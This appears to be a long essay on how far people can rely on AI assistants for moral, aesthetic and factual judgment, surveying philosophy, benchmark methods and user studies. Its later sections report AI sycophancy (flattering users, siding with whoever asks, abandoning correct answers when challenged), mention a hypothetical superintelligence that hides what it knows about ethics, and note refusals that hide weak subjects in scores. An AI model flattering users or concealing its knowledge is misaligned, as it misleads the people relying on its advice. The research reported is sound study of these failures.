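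McGrath's difficulty matters a great deal, though, for anyone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot, because they have no independent way to check its value judgments afterwards. Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, argues that no test could ever show that a machine judges values better than people do. A tester has to score the machine against some standard, such as a list of features that people associate with beauty or the opinions of supposedly wise people, and choosing any standard is itself a value judgment. Chess players can trust their engines because wins and losses show who plays better, but moral judgments produce no such results.

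Prewitt also describes how a machine's scores could rise without any improvement in the machine. If its verdicts match those of 70% of people and a third of the others start deferring to it, the match rises to 80% and the machine looks wiser.

He goes too far in saying that we can learn nothing worth taking seriously from such tests. Some advice is bad by almost anyone's standard, such as poisoning the tree at night, and a test can identify an adviser that gives it. Ranking the advisers that pass is much harder. In later work, McGrath (2023) argues that even someone who remains sceptical about moral expertise can sensibly defer to another person on a moral matter. That fits how people choose confidants, whom they trust on some questions but not others.

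### The case for taking moral advice

People often ask for moral advice, and nobody finds this troubling. In one of Sliwa's examples, a couple ask a friend whether it would be fair to expect the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. They have good reason to ask, because they would pay the difference themselves and so can't trust their own view of what is fair. Some people also have more practice than others at recognising unfairness. Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays, which people learn by seeing a great many.

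Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, sees nothing wrong with deferring to other people on moral questions. In his example, the narrator's poor cousin needs somewhere to stay for a job interview. The narrator has a tiny flat with a baby in it, and wonders whether generosity requires him to pay for a hotel. Gina, the most generous person he knows, says that it doesn't, and that he should offer the cousin a choice between a friend's couch and the narrator's own floor. Sreenivasan argues that some people have learned more about morality than others, just as parents have learned more than their children, and that the gap doesn't close as soon as the children become adults.

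An assistant has no stake in who pays for the wedding, so Sliwa's argument from bias partly applies to it. But it has only the couple's account, which may exaggerate the rich parents' wealth.

David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that deferring is sometimes a duty. Hills and Howell's objections concern the person who defers, while Enoch considers everyone a wrong decision would hurt. He reasons that people should, other things being equal, reduce their risk of doing wrong, so they must sometimes follow an adviser who is more likely to be right than they are.

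Enoch's main example, which Dowding (2023) quotes at length in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*, is narrated by an Israeli who thinks each new war is justified when it breaks out, and a few weeks later is ashamed of having thought so. His colleague Alon condemns each war from the first day. When another war begins, Alon says it is wrong. The narrator thinks his country is mostly in the right, and he has the deciding vote on funding the war. Enoch thinks the narrator should believe Alon and vote against it, because following his own opinion would expose other people to a needless risk.

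Enoch still grants that there is something fishy about moral deference. Roughly, a decent person responds to the suffering itself, not just to the information that something is wrong, which is all Alon's word provides.

Dowding agrees about the vote but denies that Alon is a moral expert. The narrator trusts Alon because, after calming down, the narrator has always come to agree with him, so Alon's advantage is that he stays calm. The narrator must therefore keep judging for himself, or he would have no record of agreement to rely on.

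Suppose Helen, a head teacher, has to decide on the day of a fight whether to exclude a pupil. She and an assistant have disagreed about 20 such cases, always because she wanted to exclude the pupil and the assistant advised against it. When she reconsidered each case a month later, she decided that the assistant had been right in 16 of them. Now they disagree in the same way about another fight, and she has until four o'clock to decide. On Enoch's principle she should keep the pupil, because by her own later standards she has usually been wrong in these disagreements. Her preference for thinking for herself would not reduce the harm to a child she wrongly excluded.

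But that count gives every mistake equal weight. If Helen is wrong, a pupil misses weeks of school, whereas if the assistant is wrong, a child goes back into a classroom with somebody who will hit him again. In 20 disagreements, following Helen's judgment leads to 16 wrongful exclusions, and following the assistant's leaves a child in danger 4 times. Following Helen's is therefore better if leaving a child in danger is more than four times as bad as a wrongful exclusion. Whether it is that bad is itself a moral question, which she must either judge herself or also leave to the assistant.

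Her record may also overstate how reliable the assistant is. She read its arguments at the time, and may have come to agree with it because they were persuasive, not because they were right. The narrator has the same problem if Alon kept talking to him. Helen could guard against it by asking only for the verdict and writing down her second thoughts before she reads any reasons. If her record still favours the assistant, and she has weighed the two kinds of mistake, Enoch's argument seems decisive for this afternoon's choice. Few people have a comparable record for the moral questions they ask a chatbot.

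Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, points out that keeping a moral belief on someone's word is generally worse than forming it that way. A person can go on believing for twenty years, on a friend's word, that arctic foxes range over a certain area, but it would be disappointing if the friend's word were still his only reason for believing that hunting them to extinction is wrong. Knutzen concludes that people should by default think moral questions through for themselves, but that urgency or a lack of ability can override the default. Helen should follow the assistant today and later spend an evening working out why she is so harsh after fights.

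### Leaving the choice of values to a machine

Enoch's argument is strongest when the adviser is nearly always right. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a machine that far surpasses human thinking in virtually every field. Under his principle of epistemic deference, we should defer to such a machine whenever feasible, because its beliefs are probably more likely than ours to be true on most topics.

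Bostrom applies the principle to the machine's own goals. He thinks that people today probably hold some grave moral errors, as earlier generations did, and that builders who wrote their own values into the machine might make those errors permanent. He would rather leave much of the work of choosing its values to the machine. Its builders could tell it to do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, an idea he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Or they could tell it to work out what is morally right and do that. Bostrom sees a danger in this second instruction, because what is morally right might turn out to be terrible for human beings. He discusses a compromise in which the machine does what people would prefer on reflection, as long as it is morally permissible.

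The principle is hard to dispute if a machine does know better. But it is difficult to establish that a particular machine does, and Prewitt's objection is an obstacle to establishing it about values. Being far better than people at mathematics or engineering, where others can check the results, is weak evidence of being better at ethics. Bostrom also argues in the same book that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. A machine might therefore work out what is right and neither do it nor tell anyone, and its superior knowledge is a reason to defer only if it reports what it knows.

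Some enthusiasts expect AI to be more than a well-informed adviser. In the Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, Gregory Kaebnick discusses a founder of AGI House, a shared home for AI developers, who said of AI that "it displaces God". Kaebnick raises Plato's question of whether things are good because God chooses them or God chooses them because they are good. He thinks the answer is easy for AI, since nothing would become good just because an AI chose it, and it is easy to imagine one choosing badly. This argument doesn't refute Bostrom's principle, because he treats the machine as a source of evidence about values, not as what makes them true.

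In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do some tasks, whether or not they can do them or would judge better than people. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was dismayed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automated therapy. Judges and therapists draw on what they have learned by living as human beings among others, and he thought a computer's intelligence would always be alien to the human problems they deal with. He added that people should not yet give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody knew how to make computers wise.

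The point about wisdom depends on how good the technology is, and it is weaker than it was. Landes and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people rated a language model's moral advice as more thoughtful and more correct than an expert's, though people may rate advice highly because it is pleasant to hear. The point about human experience would hold no matter how good computers became, but it doesn't rule out asking them for advice, since a priest who has never married can still give helpful advice about marriage. The same point is stronger against letting a computer pass sentence, because a convicted person is owed a decision by someone who can be held responsible for it.

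Pope Leo XIV also stresses human responsibility. In his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), he says AI is neither inherently evil nor morally neutral, and warns against treating it as a replacement for what is valuable in human beings. That October he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Catholic World News, October 2026).

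People can take a good deal of advice and still be responsible for what they decide. Dowding notes that governments already consult ethics commissions, which offer reasons and recommendations, but must answer for the laws that follow. However, an official who signs whatever the machine recommends technically satisfies a rule that a human must decide. Prewitt warns that keeping people in the process does little good if they have already left the thinking to the machine.

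### Three designs for a moral adviser

The amount of thinking that people hand over to an adviser depends partly on what the adviser does. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) compares several proposals. Some advocates would let the machine decide. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu (2018) proposed an adviser that works out what its user's own moral principles imply. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers (2020) proposed a Socratic adviser that questions users and leaves the conclusion to them.

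| Design | What Ruth gets | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Decides for her | A verdict on felling the beech | No agreed moral theory to build in, and her own judgement may weaken |
| Applies her principles | The choice that best fits what she says she values | Bad principles lead to bad advice, and she still skips the reasoning |
| Questions her | Questions such as what she would say to her neighbour afterwards | Slow, and only as good as the questions |

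Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser uses Ruth's own principles, so its designer doesn't have to choose a moral theory for her. But Galatolo and colleagues point out that she might hold the principle that one should cause as much suffering as possible. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that the designer must exclude some principles, and deciding which ones means taking a moral position. A milder and likely more common problem is that if Ruth's principles are slightly selfish, the adviser will help her to be selfish more consistently.

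Galatolo and colleagues favour the Socratic approach but criticise Lara and Deckers for not specifying how such an adviser should reason. They wrote their own specification and tested openly available language models against it. The models varied widely and were weakest at abductive reasoning, or reasoning to the most plausible explanation. This result matters because questions can steer people too. If an assistant keeps asking Ruth about her neighbour's feelings and never about her dark kitchen, it has more or less told her what to do.

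Ruth has all winter to decide and would probably learn most from being asked questions, while Helen needs a verdict by four o'clock. An ordinary chatbot can work in any of these ways, depending on how the user phrases the request, so the user often picks the design, usually without thinking of it as a choice.

### Beauty on someone else's word

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant held that people must judge beauty for themselves. In his example, a young poet believes his poem is beautiful, and neither the public nor his friends can persuade him otherwise. He changes his mind of his own accord years later, when practice has sharpened his taste. Kant still thought that someone who calls a thing beautiful expects everyone to agree. But they can't prove that it is beautiful, because the judgement rests on the pleasure each person takes in it.

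In the 1980 edition of *Art and Its Objects*, Richard Wollheim called a related idea the "acquaintance principle". He wrote that, unlike moral knowledge, judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of the object, and people can pass them on to one another only within very narrow limits.

Taken strictly, the principle is hard to believe. Nobody alive has seen a painting by Apelles, whom ancient writers ranked above every other Greek painter, yet it would be perverse to have no opinion on whether his pictures were any good. Aaron Meskin argued in 2004 that testimony can give people knowledge about beauty, as it can about other things. In his view, people hesitate to accept it because so much of it is unreliable, especially about art, where snobbery and fashion affect what people say. Robert Hopkins suggested in 2011 that testimony may make this knowledge available while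 a norm forbids people to use it. On that view, a person should settle aesthetic questions by experiencing the thing, however good the testimony.

A very reliable adviser would help to tell these two views apart. Suppose an assistant has recommended 50 paintings to Omar, who went to see them all and found 48 beautiful. It now recommends one in Lisbon. If Meskin is right, Omar has good grounds to believe that this one is beautiful too, and he may believe it. If Hopkins is right, the assistant's record is still not enough for him to do so. Ordinary speech slightly favours Hopkins, since Omar would say that the painting is "apparently" beautiful, and a friend might feel misled by anything stronger. But perhaps "it's beautiful" normally implies "I've seen it", in which case it would be odd for Omar to say it but not to believe it.

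Howell distinguishes deferring in action from deferring in belief. He can wear the shirt his wife recommends without having an opinion on whether it looks best, but it would be strange for him to declare that plaid looks great on plaid if he couldn't see that it does. Omar can likewise book a flight to Lisbon on the assistant's recommendation and wait until he gets there to form a view of the city.

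Howell also thinks someone indifferent to opera may sensibly accept a knowledgeable friend's word that Verdi's *Aida* is a great work, although a critic who never felt anything at a performance would fall short as a critic. For most people, the danger in deferring on taste is that once they have an opinion of *Aida*, they won't bother to listen to it. Enoch's argument rarely applies to taste, because a mistaken opinion about an opera seldom wrongs anybody. It has more force when a council is choosing a building that a whole town will have to look at.

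### Making a view one's own

In a 2026 lecture, *What Are Universities For When AI Can Think?*, the University of Hong Kong philosopher Herman Cappelen criticizes "think for yourself" as a general rule, because parents who reason for themselves about vaccines can get their children killed. But he argues that no authority, human or machine, can settle certain moral and aesthetic questions for anyone. Some have answers that depend on the person asking, such as whether rakfisk, a Norwegian dish of fermented trout, is delicious. Others may have a true answer that nobody has a reliable way to find, such as how to weigh a human life against a thousand animal lives. Cappelen thinks better AI won't help with these, because it learns from the same disagreements as everyone else.

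Models can learn to produce correct proofs from mathematical writing that contains plenty of mistakes, so flawed training text does not by itself rule out a wiser machine. Mathematicians can accept those proofs because programs check them. Nobody knows how to run such a check on claims about the value of animal lives, so the real obstacle is the one McGrath identified, and a wiser machine could exist without anyone being able to tell.

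Cappelen's central claim is that nobody can delegate taking up a view as their own. A machine may recommend an answer, but the answer becomes a belief or a commitment only when a person takes it up. That is true, but it applies equally to chemistry. Ruth also had to take up the surgeon's verdict on the wood, and she did so without thinking and without harm. Cappelen needs the further requirement that people take up moral and aesthetic views "on reflection", and the reasons for requiring reflection there and not in chemistry are largely those of Hills and Howell. Cappelen adds that a life based on other people's endorsements is not yet one's own. Yet nearly everyone starts with convictions learned from parents and teachers, so Knutzen's milder standard, that people should eventually examine such beliefs, seems fairer.

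Rakfisk is simpler. However well an assistant can predict what Omar likes, he will have to taste the fish to find out whether its prediction was right.

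## Testing how reliable the assistant is, subject by subject

Daniel, the bird photographer, could check his assistant's answers because he eventually found out what the birds were. Most people check too few answers to learn much, so they depend on tests other people have run. Those tests vary a good deal in quality, and the differences are easier for a tester to see.

### Running a test

Suppose Nadia manages an advice centre where volunteers answer questions about housing, benefits and debt, and she wants to know whether they can use an assistant. She should test it on questions that clients have actually asked, in their own words, because clients may leave out facts that a textbook question would include. One might say only that her landlord wants her out by the 14th. Nadia should test the same version of the assistant that her volunteers would use, and start a new conversation for each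 question so that one answer can't influence the next.

If a question has a settled answer, she writes it down before seeing the assistant's. If it doesn't, she mixes the assistant's answers with some from her own caseworkers, and an experienced adviser grades them all without knowing who wrote which. She records whether each answer was right, how confident it sounded and whether the assistant declined to answer. She also marks the errors that would have made a client lose money or a home.

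Suppose the assistant gets 95 of 100 housing questions right, 91 of 100 on benefits and 60 of 100 on debt. Its average is 82%, which doesn't match its accuracy on any of the three subjects and would have been lower if Nadia had happened to include more debt cases. Her volunteers can use it with some care for housing and benefits, but should not use it for debt.

A score for one subject is reliable only if it is based on enough questions. With 100 debt questions, chance alone could move the 60% by about ten points either way, and with 20 questions by more than twenty. Published tests have the same problem. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 fields, including law, biology and finance, with 206 tasks, or about 19 per field. That is enough to expose a serious weakness but not to separate two models a few points apart. The paper ranks OpenAI's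 GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but finds it bad at software engineering, so a programmer who relied on the overall ranking would choose badly.

Refusals can also distort a score. On some questions that Claude Fable 5 declines, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in its place. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI therefore published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI also found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity, which a biologist could not tell from the score that included the older model's answers.

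### Checking whether confidence means anything

Calibration is the match between how confident an answer sounds and how often such answers are right. To measure it, Nadia can ask the assistant to put a percentage on each answer, and then sort the answers by that percentage. Here are some made-up results for 200 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
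| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |

This assistant is well calibrated when it is unsure but overconfident when it is sure. When it states 95% confidence, volunteers will expect one mistake in 20 answers but get one in five. Researchers often summarise such a table by its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the share of answers at each confidence level. For this assistant, the error is (0.25 × 0) + (0.25 × 10) + (0.5 × 15), or 10 percentage points.

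An assistant can be perfectly calibrated without helping Nadia decide which answers to check. This one got 145 of the 200 answers right, so it could have had a calibration error of zero by putting 72.5% on every answer. Nadia therefore also needs to know how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Counting ties as half, the assistant in the table gets about 0.61, which is poor.

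People are often overconfident too. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel) describes an experiment in which researchers asked people and four language models to estimate how well they would do at tasks such as answering trivia and predicting American football results. Both groups tended to overestimate their performance.

### Where the strongest models stand

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and loses nothing for declining to answer. The net score can range from −100 to 100. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025), which means they were wrong on these difficult questions almost as often as they were right.

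Models have since become far more knowledgeable. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-5.5 led an earlier round of results with 57% of questions right, and that Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 79%. The company has revised the test, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the revision is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Some models have also become good at declining to answer. The company's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, which include those it declined. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4%, among the lowest. The next model on the list after Google's is LFM3-1.7B, at 8%. It is tiny by current standards, so a model can have a low rate and still know very little.

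Even assistants with the same net score can differ in how far a user can trust their answers. Suppose a bold assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, while a cautious one gets 62 right and 2 wrong and declines 36. Both have a net score of 60, but the bold assistant's answers are right 80% of the time and the cautious one's 97%. The cautious assistant is better for someone who can't check the answers, but someone who can check them easily will get more correct answers from the bold one.

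In science, GPT-6.2 Astra leads a test of research work done on a computer, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads a hard test of physics reasoning, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A model can rank first in a test that every model mostly fails, so these rankings don't show that either model is reliable.

Reliability in medicine and law is harder to judge from the published rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the model a score of 65, the highest on the company's overall index, but that index includes no test devoted to either subject. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists those tests separately, including HealthBench for medicine and Harvey LAB for law. HealthBench marks answers against criteria that doctors wrote, and tests of this kind tend to favour long answers, which have more chances to meet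 a criterion. AA-Omniscience does include questions on health and law. In an earlier round, Artificial Analysis found models from three different companies leading across its six subject areas, so the best assistant for a legal question may not be the best for a medical one.

Doing well on expert questions also doesn't guarantee good work on an ordinary job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's general capability index.

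### A plain question that many chatbots got wrong

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots. The testers entered popular questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions unchanged. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

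The average again hid large differences. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) notes that Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. The chatbots also failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

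Anthropic objected that part of the test used its interface for developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The dispute gives Nadia a good reason to test the version her volunteers use. It is still odd that Anthropic, whose best model leads the field in factual knowledge, did worst on registration deadlines. Deadlines are local and change from one election to the next, so a chatbot often has to look them up, and the accuracy of its answer then depends on the page it finds.

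The *Washington Post* found the same weakness when it asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every US county (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). Of more than 3,000 guides, 48% named no congressional district and 22% of the rest named the wrong one, so only about 41% named the right one. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors, but only because they usually named no district. ChatGPT put one Georgia county in the wrong district because it relied on a small website whose owner told the *Post*, "I'm just a guy with a laptop." Checking the answer with a second chatbot would help little if it found the same website.

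### How people misjudge an answer

Few users have seen any test results, and those who have must still judge each answer they get. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a language model's answers, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some questions were multiple-choice, in subjects up to professional level, with answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others were trivia questions, with answers from a version of GPT-4o. The researchers also extracted each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which chatbots don't normally display.

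The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did so less well, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, which suggests that the explanations conveyed very little of the information about reliability contained in the internal confidence.

People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure of. The models got only 50% to 63% right, so a reader who expected their usual performance would look overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain the difference in AUC, though, because people and models faced the same ones.

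In a further experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. People trusted an answer less when it opened with "I am not sure". They trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC for telling the two apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people were better at judging the model's answers, but their own answers were no more accurate. Someone who knows nothing about a subject can't give a better answer just because they know the model's answer is shaky. When people overruled the model on the multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. An honest "I am not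 sure" would be most useful outside an experiment, where people can ask someone else.

All three models are old now, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But the readers had trouble mainly because they didn't know the subjects, and better models don't change that. The remaining mistakes may even be harder to spot because there are fewer of them.

### Testing moral advice without a key

There is no agreed list of right answers to moral questions, so some researchers ask people to rate the advice instead. Landes and colleagues cite one such study, *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), by Danica Dillion and colleagues. In it, people rated GPT-4o's advice slightly higher than that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column.

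These ratings measure perceived expertise. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study could barely tell right answers from wrong ones even where there was an answer key, and they were swayed by length. People are probably no better at judging correctness where there is no key. A newspaper column also has to interest thousands of readers who don't have the problem, so it may not show a philosopher's advice at its best. Still, the ratings show that many people would find a chatbot's moral advice convincing, which is a reason to want a better test of it.

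One alternative is to grade the reasoning. Galatolo and colleagues argue that a model which reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons will be unreliable in unfamiliar cases. For *MoReBench* (2025), Chiu, Lee and colleagues had 53 specialists in moral philosophy write 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, each with a weight from −3 to +3. In the case of Helen, the head teacher deciding whether to exclude a pupil after a fight, an answer might get +3 for considering the safety of the child who was hit and −3 for suggesting that she hide the fight from his parents. Another language model then checked which criteria each answer met.

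The leading models of 2025 met about 80% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those for weighing one consideration against another. Models' scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge barely predicted their scores in moral reasoning, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.22, so an assistant's ability to solve hard equations is almost no evidence of how well it reasons about morality.

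Chiu and colleagues also asked two groups of experts to write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The groups scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, so the test doesn't seem to favour one verdict over another. But these scores are low for experts trying to reason well, which suggests that a good answer of ordinary length can't include everything needed for full marks.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, also blame the test more than the models. They asked three leading models to write criteria, as the philosophers had, and the models' lists covered 84% to 89% of the content of the philosophers' lists. The same models' ordinary answers had scored only about 70%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the test's rule that a criterion should fit most good answers. After GPT-5.4 rewrote those criteria and Gemini 3.1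 Pro checked the rewrites, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

This is a fair criticism of the test, but it is weaker evidence that the models are good moral advisers. Language models did the rewriting, and looser criteria are easier for any answer to meet. On the revised test, Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, above Claude Sonnet 4's 84.2. A test on which such a small model scores so high can't show which models are experts. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results concern tidy written dilemmas, and that their method can't establish whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning. For example, Helen could list every relevant consideration and still exclude a child she shouldn't.

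Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined the internals of 14 models to test whether they only imitate moral language. They found distinct internal patterns for ideas such as care, fairness and loyalty, and could shift the models' moral judgements by strengthening or weakening a pattern. The models' moral vocabulary therefore has some internal structure behind it, but they may still apply these ideas badly, just as a person can understand fairness clearly and still treat others unfairly.

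Helen can also run a simpler test, which needs no answer key or list of criteria. She describes the fight twice, in separate conversations, changing only an irrelevant detail, such as the weather that day. If the advice changes from "exclude him" to "you mustn't exclude him", at least one answer is wrong. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues (2026) in which irrelevant emotional detail shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. If the assistant fails this test, Helen shouldn't rely on its verdict about the fight, though an assistant that passes may still be consistently wrong.

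### Blind tests of poems and prose

For art, researchers usually hide who made a work and ask people what they think of it. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) showed people poems by well-known poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and Sylvia Plath, alongside imitations by ChatGPT. Participants identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Other participants rated the imitations higher than the real poems on qualities such as beauty and rhythm, though people gave lower ratings when told a poem was by an AI.

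Most of these participants rarely read poetry. Porter and Machery suggest that they liked the imitations because they were simpler and easier to understand, and that they mistook the difficulty of the real poems for incoherence from a machine. A reader who knew Plath's work might well have chosen differently.

A later study by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) compared the judgments of expert and ordinary readers. Trained writers and leading AI models imitated 50 award-winning authors in short passages. When the models worked from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human writers' passages, while ordinary readers' preferences were mixed. But when the researchers gave ChatGPT further training on an author's complete works, the experts preferred its passages to the human writers'.

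Blind preference is a good measure of what people will enjoy. It is less useful to Omar, who wants to know which paintings are worth a flight to Lisbon, because these studies tested the models as writers and he needs a critic. Plenty of good poets are poor judges of other people's poems. A more relevant test would be to have the assistant rank works Omar hasn't seen, then compare its ranking with his own after he has spent time with them. His 48 successes out of 50 are a start, but he should also visit some paintings the assistant advised him to skip, because he may find most paintings beautiful.

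## Checking what shapes the answers: agreement with the user, persuasion and the developer's choices

When Nadia tests an assistant for her advice centre, she asks each question neutrally. Her clients, like most people who ask about their own affairs, hope for a particular answer. They let slip which one, object if they get a different one, and read the arguments the assistant gives in reply. An assistant that scores 90% on Nadia's questions may be right less often in those conversations. Its developer may also have told it how to handle certain subjects, which a test on housing law wouldn't reveal.

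### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, and it comes partly from how developers train chatbots. People compare pairs of a chatbot's answers and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like, and then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues that traces sycophancy partly to biases in these preferences.

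Training can greatly amplify a slight preference for flattery. Suppose people choose a flattering answer over an equally good frank one 60% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 2, and the chatbot starts out giving each kind equally often. In a simplified version of the standard method, training changes the chatbot's odds of flattering to (3/2)^k, where k increases with how hard the developer trains for approval. The chatbot flatters 60% of the time if k is 1, 88% if k is 5, and 98% if k is 10.

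In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

Daniel, the bird photographer, is an example of how flattery can make an assistant less accurate. In ordinary light, he and the assistant agree on 66 birds in 100, and about 95% of those shared answers are right. If he typed his guess into the question, and the assistant went along with it in half the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed, they would agree on 83 birds in 100, but only about 80% of the shared answers would be right. The assistant's accuracy would fall from 90% to 80% because it deferred to his guesses.

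### What flattering advice does to a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One set of cases consisted of 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer in all of them, but the models took the writer's side in 51%.

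The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel of this kind and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel from their own lives with a flattering or a franker chatbot. In the first experiment, people who got the flattering reply rated themselves about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. In the third, the differences were about one point and 10%.

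The 10% drop is a modest effect. It is about half a point on the scale, and it measures what people said they would do after a single conversation. The experiments also had no group that received no advice, so part of the difference may come from frank replies making people more doubtful, not from flattering ones making them more certain. Either way, the chatbot people happened to get affected how they saw the same kind of quarrel.

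Participants had little chance of noticing this. They rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Telling them that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference, and neither did making the reply less warm. People who thought the adviser was objective were swayed more. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the study suggests that the effect arose partly because the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

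Reddit votes are a harsh standard for judging chatbots, though. Van Nuenen (2026) argues in *Recognition Without Authorization* that votes on a similar forum, r/relationship_advice, favour blunt and certain replies. He compared the forum's most popular advice with that of four inexpensive models on 11,565 posts. The models recommended leaving only about half as often as the forum did in cases where it overwhelmingly urged the writer to leave. Many of those cases involved abuse or danger, and the models often recognised the harm. He thinks safety training may be one cause. So a chatbot can be too ready to approve of what someone has done and also too slow to tell them to get out. In both cases it avoids saying something unwelcome, which does the most damage when the user wants a verdict rather than help thinking.

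Ruth can check for flattery by asking about the beech once as herself and then, in a new conversation, as the ninety-year-old neighbour, giving the same facts in the same order. If the assistant tells Ruth that she may fell the tree but tells the neighbour that felling it would be wrong, it is siding with whoever is asking.

### What an assistant does when the user objects

Users can also get agreement by arguing. Alnasser and colleagues put 210 questions to 14 models, objected to the answers with prepared lines such as "That's completely false", and collected 32,340 replies. About 96% of the models' first answers to factual questions were right, so nearly all the objections to those answers were mistaken.

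Across all the questions, the models kept their original claim 65% of the time, softened it 18% of the time, and dropped or replaced it in the rest. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.2 abandoning its claim in 0.8% of replies and a small, older DeepSeek model in 40%. Polite language didn't reliably indicate whether a model had changed its claim. The models said something accommodating in 85% of replies and apologised in 33%, but they kept the original claim in 59% of the replies with an apology. A user who reads only the apology may wrongly think the assistant has changed its answer.

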